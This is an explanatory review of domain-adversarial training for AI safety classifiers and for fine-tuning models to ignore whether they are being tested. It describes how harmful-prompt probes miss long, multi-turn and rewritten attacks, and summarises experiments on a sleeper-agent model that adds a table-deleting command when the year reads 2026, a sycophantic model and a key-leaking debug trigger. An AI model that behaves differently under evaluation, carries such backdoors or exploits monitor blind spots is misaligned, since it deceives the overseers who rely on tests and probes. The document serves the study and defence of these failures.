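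For shares of 50% and 0.1%, d_Y is about 0.554. When the features match exactly, d_Z is 0 and the bound is about 0.153. This is much weaker than 0.499 but consistent with it, since both are lower bounds. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest available. In their example with U(−1,0) and U(1,2), the two labels are equally common in both domains, so the bound is 0 although the errors sum to 1.

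If the features separate harmful from harmless inputs perfectly in both domains, a domain classifier can label every harmful input "evaluation" and everything else "deployment". It is then right about 50% of evaluation prompts and 99.9% of deployment traffic, or 75% on average. In this setting, a domain classifier stuck at 50% would be evidence that the safety classifier fails in at least one domain, even though domain-adversarial training usually counts that result as success. Ganin and Lempitsky's advice to look for a high domain-classifier error would therefore favour the wrong training runs.

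### What happens in experiments

Real training rarely produces exactly matching features, so the damage could be smaller in practice. Wu and colleagues first tested DANN on artificial data in which the two labels were equally common in the source but split 10% to 90% in the target. A network without adaptation reached 89.4% accuracy on the target, while DANN reached only 59.1%. Under the theorem, a perfect source classifier with exactly matching features could reach at most 60%.

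They then used MNIST and USPS, another dataset of handwritten digits. The source always contained all ten digits in equal proportions. The target contained either all of them or only half.

| Task | Digits in target | No adaptation | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | All | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| MNIST to USPS | 0 to 4 | 74.3% | 50.0% |
| MNIST to USPS | 5 to 9 | 59.5% | 28.2% |
| USPS to MNIST | All | 49.4% | 81.9% |
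| USPS to MNIST | 0 to 4 | 69.4% | 57.6% |
| USPS to MNIST | 5 to 9 | 30.3% | 37.1% |

DANN helped a lot when the label proportions matched across the two domains. When half of the digits were missing from the target, it lowered accuracy in three cases out of four. Matching the features exactly would send half of the predictions to digits that never occur in the target, so accuracy could not exceed 50%. In one case accuracy was 57.6%, so the match was not exact there.

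Zhao and colleagues tracked DANN's accuracy during training on MNIST, USPS and SVHN. In all four tasks that they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline alone is weak evidence for the theorem, because the label proportions in the original datasets differ only modestly and adversarial training can deteriorate for other reasons. The decline became steeper when they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the source, which is stronger evidence because the theorem predicts it.

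Johansson and colleagues used MNIST as the source and a version of MNIST with some digits removed as the target. A network trained on the source alone should do well on this target, since every kind of target image also occurs in the source. DANN got steadily worse as they removed more digits. They then froze DANN's features and retrained only the final classifier, this time with target labels. The retrained network did almost as well as one trained entirely on target labels, so the features had evidently kept the information needed to recognise the digits. The errors came from the position of the target features relative to the source features, which caused a classifier trained on the source to misclassify them. This suggests that lost information was the smaller problem, at least for digits.

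### Matching within each label

One reply is to match the domains separately for each label, so that harmful user messages have the same distribution of features as harmful evaluation prompts, and likewise for harmless ones. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls this condition generalized label shift. Ordinary label shift would require the harmful messages themselves to have the same distribution as the harmful prompts. Under generalized label shift they may differ, for example in how often they contain typos, as long as the feature extractor removes the differences.

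If the condition holds, any classifier on those features has the same miss rate and false-alarm rate in both domains. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that its source and target errors then sum to at most twice the higher of these two rates. For example, if a classifier misses 5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, its source and target errors sum to at most 10%, however rare harmful requests are in traffic.

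Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that if the label shares differ between domains, features cannot match both within each label and overall, as DANN tries to make them, unless they have lost some of the information that tells the labels apart. They also prove that no feature extractor can correct for label shift by itself, so the source examples must be reweighted too. If features match within each label and the weights are right, the weighted source error equals the target error. For example, a classifier that misses 20% of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has an error of 10.5% on a balanced evaluation set. Reweighting that set to match traffic in which one message in a thousand is harmful gives the error on that traffic, about 1%.

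To match features within labels without labeling the traffic, Tachet des Combes and colleagues weight each source example by its label's share of the target divided by that label's share of the source. In the running example, a harmful evaluation prompt gets a weight of 0.002 and a harmless one 1.998. Gradient reversal then matches the traffic to this weighted evaluation set, in which harmful prompts are as rare as in deployment.

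The algorithm estimates the weights from the classifier's own output. Suppose the classifier flags 95% of harmful evaluation prompts and 5% of harmless ones. If a share π of traffic is harmful, it should flag 0.95π + 0.05(1 − π) of all traffic. The developer observes the flagging rate and solves for π. The algorithm repeats this calculation after each pass through the data.

On 100 tasks made from MNIST and USPS with various digits removed, the weighted version beat plain DANN every time, by 6.6 points on average. On another version of the digit tasks, which removed 70% of the source examples for half the digits, it raised accuracy from 83.2% to about 92.5%, and the true weights gave 94.5%. But Tachet des Combes and colleagues reported each network's best test accuracy during training, which can't be identified without target labels. The label shift in the 100 tasks was also mild, with a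 Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance used above) of up to 0.1, compared with 0.31 for shares of 50% and 0.1%.

This method is hard to apply to safety data. The source data must contain both labels, but benchmarks such as AdvBench and HarmBench consist only of harmful requests, so a developer would have to add harmless prompts. Estimating the weights also requires error rates to be almost the same in the source data and in traffic. If the false-alarm rate in traffic is 6% instead of 5%, the calculation gives a harmful share of 1.2%, twelve times the true value. If the rate is 4%, the estimated share is negative, so the algorithm sets it to zero, which removes harmful prompts from the matching. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the weights stabilize once training has converged, but not that they reach the true values.

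Even with perfect weights, the domain classifier gets almost no signal from the harmful messages. Suppose 1,000 of every million messages in traffic are harmful, and training matches the harmless messages perfectly but gives the harmful ones the features of harmless ones. The safety classifier then misses every harmful message in traffic. Yet the best possible domain classifier, shown equal amounts of weighted evaluation data and traffic, would be right only 50.05% of the time, which is too close to chance for any realistic training run to pick up.

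Tachet des Combes and colleagues give a condition under which matching the weighted distributions ensures a match within each label. The features must fall into separate regions, one per label, and the regions must be the same in both domains. They acknowledge that this assumption may seem strong, and observe that if such regions exist, a perfect classifier also exists. For a safety classifier, the condition means no harmful message has the features of a harmless one, which is what the developer wanted to establish.

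The mix of inputs within the harmful label can also differ between evaluation and deployment. If half of the harmful evaluation prompts use role-play but only 1% of harmful deployment messages do, the features within that label can match only if they leave out role-play. Leaving it out may not affect accuracy, or it may remove information the classifier needs.

### Relaxed alignment

Wu and colleagues propose asking for less. Instead of identical distributions, they require only that no feature be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source, for some chosen β. Target features must lie where source features are reasonably common, but some source features may be rare or absent in the target. Traffic could then leave the harmful region nearly empty. (Johansson and colleagues likewise argue for measuring whether the source covers the target, and not whether the distributions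 are equal.)

For the 50% and 0.1% example, 1 + β has to be at least 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2. With a balanced evaluation set, a value of 2 is enough for any share of harmful traffic. The developer would therefore not need to know the share in advance, which is an advantage over reweighting. The drawback is modest. In the ideal case, the bound on the target error is 1 + β times the source error, so a value of 2 doubles the bound.

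On Wu and colleagues' artificial data, all five variants of the method reached at least 99.5% accuracy with β = 4, compared with DANN's 59.1%. The digit results were more mixed. For MNIST to USPS with only the digits 5 to 9 in the target, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 67.5%, depending on the variant and β. All the results beat DANN's 28.2%, but two fell below the 59.5% of a network without adaptation. When the source and target label shares matched, some variants did worse than DANN, and picking a good variant would again require target labels.

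Relaxing the requirement makes a good solution possible but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. With 1 + β = 2, the classifier could flag almost none of the traffic or almost all of it. To rule out bad solutions, Wu and colleagues assume that the target inputs form connected clusters, that each cluster has a single label, and that each overlaps with the source. In their example, the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target contains medium-sized and large ones. The medium-sized cats link the large cats to labelled examples. A continuous feature extractor cannot split a connected cluster across the gap between "cat" and "dog", so the large cats also get the right label. Zhao's counterexample violates the overlap assumption because none of its target inputs overlap with the source.

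A broad evaluation set might come close to meeting the assumption for ordinary harmless traffic, but the assumption is harder to meet for harmful traffic. A new jailbreak or an unfamiliar encoding can form a cluster with no counterpart among the evaluation prompts, and the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy on that cluster. It is also hard to keep harmful and harmless prompts in separate clusters. "Write a phishing email" and "how do I recognise a phishing email?" share their topic and much of their wording, so a chain of similar prompts could connect them.

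A developer can improve the overlap directly by labelling more kinds of prompts from the traffic and adding them to the source. Johansson and colleagues think this is usually better than creating overlap by discarding information. It takes human labelling time, which unsupervised adaptation was supposed to save, but it doesn't depend on a feature extractor happening to find the right match.

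## Has domain-adversarial training worked on text and on safety classifiers?

In theory, domain-adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy on the target domain, depending on labels the developer cannot see, so experiments are a better guide to its effect. In the original text experiments, which used Amazon reviews, DANN beat an ordinary network by only 0.2 points.

### Gains with older networks

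*Reversing Gradients in Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Question Deduplication and Textual Entailment* (Kamath, Gupta and Carvalho, 2019) reported some of the largest gains on text. The first task was to decide whether two forum questions ask the same thing. The source was 240,000 labelled question pairs from Quora, and the targets were five smaller forums with 3,000 to 7,000 labelled training pairs each. The second task was textual entailment, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its source had 550,000 pairs, and its two targets had 23,000 and 6,800.

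The network processed sentences with an LSTM, a design common before today's language models, and computed two sets of features, one shared across domains and one domain-specific. Gradient reversal trained the shared features to make the domain hard to predict. A second domain classifier, without reversal, trained the domain-specific features to make the domain easy to predict. The label predictor used both sets.

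Accuracy rose on all seven targets, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. The largest gain was on the entailment dataset SICK, from 69.5% to 76.4%. On a tax forum, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.3%.

These figures probably overstate what gradient reversal contributed. The baseline network learned only from labelled target examples, while the adapted networks also learned from the much larger source dataset. Kamath and colleagues give no result for a network trained on both sets of labels without a domain classifier, so much of the gain could come from the extra labelled data. A fairer comparison is with a version that used the same data and the same two sets of features, but trained the domain classifier itself to fail instead of reversing its gradient. Gradient reversal beat that version by 0.8 to 3.7 points.

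The experiment also differs from the safety problem in that every target had labels for both training and tuning. Even in this experiment, hiding the domain completely by removing the domain-specific features lowered accuracy on SICK by 2.6 points, to 73.8%.

### Little gain with pretrained models

Research on text soon moved to pretrained transformers such as BERT, which learn general patterns of language from a large body of text before training on a particular task. Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, tested gradient reversal on BERT and the smaller DistilBERT. The tasks were to classify Amazon reviews of four kinds of product as positive or negative, and to detect rumours in 5,802 tweets about five news events. They held out one kind of product or one event at a time, trained on labelled examples from the rest, and gave the domain classifier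 unlabelled text from the held-out one. A developer with unlabelled deployment traffic would be in much the same position.

Plain DistilBERT classified 89.5% of the reviews correctly. With gradient reversal, accuracy was 89.6% or 89.3%, depending on which layer fed the domain classifier. On rumours, the F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, fell from 62.3 to 61.7 at one layer and 61.4 at the other. BERT did slightly worse with gradient reversal on both tasks and at both layers.

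Gradient reversal did change the features. In plots of the rumour data, the tweets became less spread out, and with some versions of the network, tweets from the held-out event mixed with those from other events. Wright and Augenstein suggest that accuracy barely moved because large pretrained models are already fairly robust across domains. An older network trained adversarially but without pretraining had reached 79.2% on the same reviews, about ten points below DistilBERT with no adaptation. Wright and Augenstein gave the adversarial loss a weight of only 0.003, so their results provide little evidence about what a larger weight would have done.

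In *UDALM*, Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021) applied stronger adversarial pressure and found that it lowered accuracy. They trained BERT on labelled reviews of one kind of product and tested it on reviews of another, using the same 12 product pairs as the original DANN experiments. Training on the source alone gave an average accuracy of 89.9%. Domain-adversarial training gave 87.7% and was worse on all 12 pairs.

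Adversarial training did more damage than this comparison suggests, because Karouzos and colleagues had first given BERT extra pretraining on unlabelled reviews from the target. With that pretraining and ordinary training on the source, BERT reached 90.8%, so using adversarial training instead lowered the score by about three points. It also made results vary about twice as much between runs. These were the best results they could get after trying weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and a schedule that raised the weight gradually.

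In some runs the model learned to label source reviews "target" and target reviews "source". This swap makes the domain loss large, which is what the feature extractor is trained to do, but features that allow a consistent swap still separate the two domains. In standard gradient reversal, the domain classifier is trained to label the domains correctly, so it should soon correct the swap. Some of the harm may therefore come from how this team set up the training. Another group's more elaborate adversarial method for BERT averaged 90.1% on the same pairs, about the same as no adaptation.

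The table shows the results on Amazon reviews. The rows are not strictly comparable, because Wright and Augenstein trained on three kinds of product at once, while the others trained on one.

| Experiment | Model | Ordinary training | With gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DANN experiments | Small network | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| Wright and Augenstein | DistilBERT | 89.5% | 89.3% to 89.6% |
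| Wright and Augenstein | BERT | 91.0% | 90.6% to 90.8% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | BERT | 89.9% | 87.7% |

Karouzos and colleagues still found a use for unlabelled target text. Their method hides 15% of the words in the target reviews and trains the model to fill them in while it learns the sentiment task from labelled source data. It reached 91.7% accuracy, the best result in their comparison. It hardly reduced the proxy A-distance between the domains, whereas adversarial training reduced that distance and lost accuracy. The original DANN experiments had shown a similar mismatch between distance and accuracy with mSDA.

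### A broader benchmark

Product reviews are only one kind of data, and perhaps an easy one for BERT. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) ran a much broader test in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the two domains differ for practical reasons, such as a new hospital, country or set of users. They then compared several ways of using these examples in more than 600 experiments.

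Most of the methods did not beat ordinary training on the labelled source data. DANN had a lower average score than ordinary training on each of the six datasets where it was tested, although on two of them the difference was well within the variation between runs. On images of tissue from a new hospital, ordinary training identified tumours with 82.0% accuracy and DANN with 68.4%.

The Amazon task in WILDS is to predict the star rating of reviews by people who do not appear in the training data. The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so the model is more accurate for about nine in ten reviewers. Ordinary training scored 54.2% and DANN 53.3%. When Sagawa and colleagues gave the model the true ratings of the "unlabelled" reviews, it still scored only 56.4%, so DANN had little room to improve on ordinary training.

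WILDS also includes a dataset of toxic online comments, which is much closer to safety classification, but the results table has no entry for DANN on it. Ordinary training scored 66.6% on the group of comments where the classifier did worst. The two other methods that Sagawa and colleagues tried scored within a point of that.

These results deserve more weight than most in this field. Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings using labelled data from separate validation domains, so the gains and losses do not depend on having seen the target's labels. They also ran their code on a standard benchmark, where a model trained on photographs has to recognise sketches, and DANN beat ordinary training there. The poor results in WILDS are therefore unlikely to come from a faulty implementation. A method that works between photographs and sketches may not work between different hospitals or reviewers.

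### A test on attack prompts

The experiment closest to the safety problem is in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which studies classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The harmless ones include office emails and ordinary requests to chatbots.

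The classifiers were probes on the activations of four open language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen-3.5. For the main results on Llama, the probe was a logistic regression on the final layer's activations at the last token of the user's message. The language model stayed fixed.

Developers usually test such a classifier on held-out prompts from its training datasets. This can be misleading when a dataset contains only malicious or only harmless prompts. Fomin had 17 datasets after merging two very similar ones. Six are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so for more than half of them, recognising the dataset is enough to get the label right. A probe could learn that anything that looks like an Enron email is harmless, and score very well without detecting attacks.

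Fomin therefore also trained each probe on 16 of the 17 datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every dataset. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.996 with the usual test and 0.912 with this stricter one. The probe scored a randomly chosen harmless prompt above a randomly chosen attack 0.4% of the time in the usual test and 8.8% of the time on unseen datasets. The AUROC dropped by 8.0 points for Gemma and by about 15 and 17 points for the two Qwen models.

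Results varied widely across datasets. On SafeGuard, a collection of mixed prompts, accuracy fell by about one percentage point, to 96.7%. On jayavibhav, another such collection, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when it had trained on others like them and 17.4% when it had not. It caught 91% of AdvBench's harmful requests but only 43% of HarmBench's, although both sets consist of direct requests for harmful content. When Fomin left both out of training, accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on one had evidently helped with the other.

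Choosing a threshold was also difficult. A probe outputs a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the score above which a prompt is flagged. The best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. A developer who sets the threshold on evaluation prompts could therefore get very different rates of misses and false alarms in deployment, even if the probe still ranks attacks above harmless prompts.

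### What gradient reversal did there

The datasets were easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was 96.6% accurate, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of mostly zero values, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. With the raw activations that the main safety probe used, accuracy was 89.1%.

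Domain-adversarial training looks well suited to hiding such strong cues. Fomin tried it and six other remedies. The table shows by how many percentage points each one changed performance on unseen datasets, with a set of random projections for comparison.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| DANN, with a classifier that names the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
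| Removing 16 random directions | −0.02 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Deleting 22 features that depend on particular datasets (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap. Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point drop in AUC, but they appear to be changes in accuracy, which was 81.8% without any remedy. If so, the two aren't directly comparable. Even so, a gain of 0.4 points is tiny next to the 25 points the probe lost on jayavibhav.

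DANN's average effect also combines large gains and losses on individual datasets. Accuracy rose by about 13 points on BIPIA, a set of prompt injections in emails, code and tables, and fell by 9 on Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password. BIPIA makes up a seventh of all the prompts. If the average weights datasets by size, as Fomin's main average does, BIPIA alone would have added almost two points to it, and the other datasets must have lost accuracy on average. Fomin found no settings that both raised average accuracy and gave stable results across random seeds.

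Deleting individual features did not help much either. Fomin found that 14 of the 50 most important features for Llama were shortcuts, meaning that the probe relied on them only when a particular dataset was in the training data. Deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because the probe could get the same information from other features.

### Why source cues and safety cues overlap

The projection experiment is the most informative of the seven. In Llama, the probe's input is an activation made up of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Fomin found the 16 directions that best identify the dataset and removed each activation's component along them. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points. If those directions carried only irrelevant information about the source, removing them should have raised accuracy or left it unchanged. Fomin also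 removed 16 random directions in each of ten trials, which made almost no difference, so the loss did not come merely from having fewer dimensions.

A second measurement agrees with this. About 9.2% of the safety probe's weight lay within the 16 dataset directions, compared with 0.4% for random directions. The probe was therefore using some of the information that identifies the dataset, so removing that information also removed some of the evidence of an attack. Fomin says this is consistent with a partial overlap between the two signals but does not prove that they are causally entangled.

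Two of the datasets show how cues to a prompt's source can either help or mislead the probe. InjecAgent hides malicious instructions in the output of software tools, and the probe's accuracy on it fell by 34.4 points after the projection. Tool output is a strong sign that a prompt comes from InjecAgent, but it also contains the attack. LLMail hides instructions in emails, and accuracy on it rose by 21.4 points. One plausible explanation is that the probe had learned from the Enron data that emails are harmless, and the projection weakened that association. Gradient reversal would treat both cases the same way, since its signal depends only on whether a feature identifies the source.

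Some of the overlap comes from how the benchmark was built. Every prompt in AdvBench is harmful, and every prompt in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, is harmless. A feature that perfectly identifies harm would therefore also separate AdvBench from Dolly. This is the most extreme form of label shift, so the theory already predicts problems for DANN on this data.

That makes it hard to say how much of the overlap is due to language models and how much to these 17 datasets. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points on five unseen datasets that contain a reasonable mix of harmful and harmless prompts, so one-sided datasets do not fully explain the fall. Repeating the projection on mixed datasets alone would help to separate the two explanations, as would matching the datasets within each label, which was not among the seven remedies.

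The distinction affects which remedies could work. Adding harmless prompts to the evaluation set, or reweighting it, could reduce an overlap that came only from label shares. Neither change would be enough if language models represent attacks and formats together.

### The missing experiment

In Fomin's test, DANN was trained without any examples from the held-out dataset, even unlabelled ones, so it learned only to hide the differences among the other 16. A developer with deployment traffic could include unlabelled examples from that traffic in training. Fomin's result is therefore evidence about generalising to an unknown domain, and only indirect evidence about adapting to a known one.

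Unlabelled traffic could make DANN work better than it did in Fomin's experiments, because the domain classifier would be trained on the differences between the training data and deployment traffic. The BERT experiments are a reason not to expect much, since those models were given unlabelled target text and still gained little or nothing. Fomin also did limited tuning and leaves open that better settings exist. None of the 17 datasets is a sample of a released model's traffic, so the drop in deployment could be larger or smaller than the one Fomin measured.

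A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that uses gradient reversal to adapt a safety classifier to unlabelled chat logs. The nearest recent example is *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), which describes a classifier that tracks risk over several turns of a conversation. It uses gradient reversal once to hide the conversation's length and once to hide which family of threats an attack belongs to. The second use is meant to help the classifier detect families of attack that were not in the training data. Hiding the family makes more sense than hiding whether a prompt came from a benchmark, because two families of attack can share the label "harmful".

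The results depended on how many families the training data contained. With five families, each left out in turn, gradient reversal did slightly better on average than Deep CORAL, which matches the variances and correlations of features without an adversary. With only two families to train on, gradient reversal scored 0.259 and Deep CORAL scored 0.385. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* attributes the difference to excessive pressure from the reversed gradient and recommends Deep CORAL when adversarial training becomes unstable. Evaluation prompts and deployment traffic are only two domains, although a developer could split them further, for example by dividing the prompts by benchmark and the traffic by product.

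### What helped Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind had to solve a version of this problem for Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were relatively short, but users can send Gemini up to about a million tokens at once. To test the probes on long inputs, the team placed attack requests before, after or between large amounts of code from public repositories.

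A simple linear probe, which scores every token and averages the scores, missed 99.1% of these long attacks because the harmful tokens barely change the average. For example, if 100 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, compared with −1 for code with no attack in it. Averaging works well in a short prompt, where the request makes up most of the text.

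The team fixed this by changing how the probe combines its scores. The probe they selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the score for the whole prompt, so harmless code elsewhere no longer dilutes the score of an attack. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks, although it was trained only on the shorter prompts. The table compares it with three other probes. The rewritten attacks in the last column are requests that another Gemini model disguised as part of a story.

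| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, highest window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |

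Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, because they contain more text that the probe could wrongly score as suspicious. One variant that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

More varied training data also helped. Adding long prompts to the training set cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3% without changing how the probe combines its scores, but it made training 22 times as expensive. All the probes also trained on multi-turn conversations and on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable architecture and diverse training data to perform well across different kinds of input.

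They also trained on real traffic, using prompts from one Google product as examples of harmless use, and checked for false alarms on traffic from a different product. If only one message in a thousand is harmful, labelling all of the traffic "harmless" is right 99.9% of the time and takes almost no work. Training on this traffic teaches a classifier what ordinary use looks like, whereas gradient reversal would try to make the classifier ignore that information. Such training can reduce false alarms, but it does not supply examples of the attacks that the classifier misses.

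The team did not try gradient reversal, so the study cannot show that it would have done worse. It seems unlikely to have fixed the linear probe, though, because averaging over 900,000 tokens leaves little trace of the attack, and making the averages for long and short prompts look alike would not restore it. The team could fix the problem because they knew that length was the difference that mattered and could work out why it caused errors, whereas a domain classifier only detects that two sets of prompts differ.

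The Gemini results also have limits. They cover one kind of misuse, and the team trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on labelled validation data. That selection cannot explain most of the improvement, because it usually lowered the combined error by only about 0.003, while switching from the linear probe to the best architecture lowered a typical run's error from 0.064 to 0.025. A more serious limit is that the selected probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and more than two fifths of the rewritten ones.

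New attacks of this kind may require labels from deployment. *LiSA* (2026) describes a safety classifier that learns from reports of its own mistakes. At the end of each day in a simulated deployment, it receives the correct labels for cases it got wrong and updates its memory before the next day. Two of the three test sets concern privacy, where a small change in context can change the right answer. Getting these reports would be difficult in a real deployment. Users complain when a classifier blocks a harmless request, but someone who gets help with an attack has no reason to report it.

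## Can the tested model be trained to ignore that it is being tested?

Developers can also apply gradient reversal to the tested model itself, but for consistent behaviour rather than accurate labels. They try to remove the information the model would need to behave well in tests and badly in use. If a request produces the same features in both settings, the model's next word must also be the same, so good behaviour in the test should continue after release.

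The training data should contain the same requests in both the evaluation and deployment settings. Otherwise most of the harmful requests would come from the evaluation set, and gradient reversal would weaken the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which it needs in order to refuse the harmful ones.

### Regime-blind fine-tuning

In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tried to train two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to ignore whether they were being tested. The method is called regime-blind fine-tuning, where a "regime" is either evaluation or deployment. The domain classifier is a two-layer probe that reads the output of the model's final block at the last token, the last set of features before the model chooses its next token.

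Training uses DANN's objective. The language model serves as both feature extractor and label predictor, and the answers in the training data serve as the labels. Each step updates the probe and then the language model. Training changes only a small set of added weights, called LoRA adapters, and each run lasts 80 steps.

The protocol has two phases. In the first, Santos-Grueiro records the model's behaviour as the reversal strength λ rises steadily from 0 to its maximum over the training run. This scan shows roughly where behaviour changes, but it can't separate the effect of stronger reversal from that of longer training, since both increase together. The second phase is meant to separate them by restarting from the original model and keeping λ fixed at a value from the region where behaviour changed. The paper lists the fixed values for this phase, but its results tables summarize only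 the scans.

### Three artificial cases

In each experiment, an artificial cue stands in for the difference between a test and real use.

In the sycophancy case, the cue is a line about the user. The model is trained to tell a scientist that the Earth is a sphere and a flat-earther that it is flat. The training data contain only two examples, each repeated 60 times.

The second case is a sleeper agent, a model whose bad behaviour appears only after a trigger. The model learns to write an ordinary database query when the prompt gives the year as 2025, and to add a command that deletes the table when the year is 2026.

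In the data leakage case, the model reveals a memorised key when the prompt contains a debug tag. The training answers are harmless with and without the tag, and none of the listed examples contains the key, so it is unclear how the model memorised it.

In these cases the cue is one short string in a fixed place, such as a year or a debug tag, so the model doesn't have to work out from realistic evidence whether it is in a test. Evaluation prompts, however, differ from deployment traffic in topic, formatting and style.

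Santos-Grueiro measured risk, meaning how often the bad behaviour occurs, with a single fixed prompt per case. The model always outputs its most probable next token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. A simple rule then searches the answer for strings such as "flat" or "DROP", so the risk in each case can only be 0% or 100%.

Sudden drops in measured risk are hard to interpret because the tests count only the answer the model prints. In the sycophancy data, the two answers are equally common, so if the features lost all trace of the user's persona, the model could do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%. The printed answer would then depend on which was slightly ahead. If the probability of the sycophantic answer, "flat", fell from 51% to 49%, the measured risk would fall from 100% to 0%. The sycophancy and sleeper-agent tests also reuse prompts from the training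 data, so they don't show whether the change carries over to other questions.

### Six different outcomes

The table shows what happened as λ rose. A probe at chance can no longer tell which cue the prompt contained.

| Case | Model | Bad behaviour | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Qwen | Stopped at about λ = 1.0 | Near chance from about 0.5 |
| Sycophancy | Llama | Stopped at about 0.375, then returned | Above chance when the behaviour stopped, near chance only at much higher λ |
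| Sleeper agent | Qwen | Never stopped | Always accurate |
| Sleeper agent | Llama | Stopped between about 0.56 and 0.75, then returned | Conflicting reports |
| Data leakage | Qwen | Stopped at about 0.83 | Fell to near chance at the same point |
| Data leakage | Llama | Stopped between about 0.44 and 0.63, returned, then stopped again | No clean fall to chance |

Only the data leakage case in Qwen matched the theory's prediction that the cue and the bad behaviour would disappear together. In Qwen's sycophancy case, the probe stopped detecting the cue at about half the strength needed to change the behaviour, so over much of the range tested, the model still agreed with the flat-earther even though the probe could no longer detect who was asking. In Llama's sycophancy case, the behaviour changed while the probe could still detect the cue. Probe failure was therefore neither necessary nor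 sufficient for a change in behaviour.

The failures that returned are the most worrying for a developer. Santos-Grueiro suggests that gradient reversal first disrupts the easiest way of representing the cue, and that stronger reversal then leads the model to represent it in another way. If so, increasing λ for extra safety could bring back behaviour that a lower value had removed. The highest values also made Llama's loss on the training answers unstable in the leakage case, although the abstract reports no measurable drop in usefulness.

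The paper's reported results are inconsistent. For the sleeper agent in Llama, the probe's accuracy was near chance according to a figure caption, but never got that low according to the main text and a table. The abstract places the sycophancy transition at moderate strength, but the figure for Qwen shows it at about 1.0. The fixed strength used in Qwen's second phase, supposedly from the middle of that transition, is 0.06. These conflicts make the exact thresholds unreliable, but the experiments do show that gradient reversal can change a cue-dependent behaviour in a language model, at least on the prompt that a researcher is monitoring.

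### What the bound guarantees

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use. Write Z for everything the model sees in an interaction and R for the regime, with evaluation and deployment equally likely. Each response has a loss between 0 and B, where a higher loss means a worse outcome. The gap is the difference between the average loss in evaluation and in deployment. The theorem is

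gap ≤ B √(2 I(Z; R))

I(Z; R), the mutual information between the interaction and the regime, measures how much seeing the interaction reduces uncertainty about the regime. It is 0 if the interaction is uninformative about the regime and ln 2 (about 0.693) if it always reveals the regime.

The proof starts from the fact that a response can depend on the regime only through what the model sees, so the response can't carry more information about the regime than the interaction does. If the response carries little, its distribution must be similar in the two regimes, and the probability of any set of responses can differ by at most √(2I). If a given response always has the same loss, the average loss can differ by at most B√(2I).

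Suppose the model sees one cue that points to the correct regime with some fixed probability. The bound then works out as follows.

| How often the cue is right | I(Z; R) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.10 B |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.62 B |
| 95% | 0.495 | 0.99 B |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1.18 B |

Every loss lies between 0 and B, so the gap can never exceed B. The bound therefore gives no information once a cue is right slightly more than 95% of the time, and in all three of Santos-Grueiro's cases the cue is right every time.

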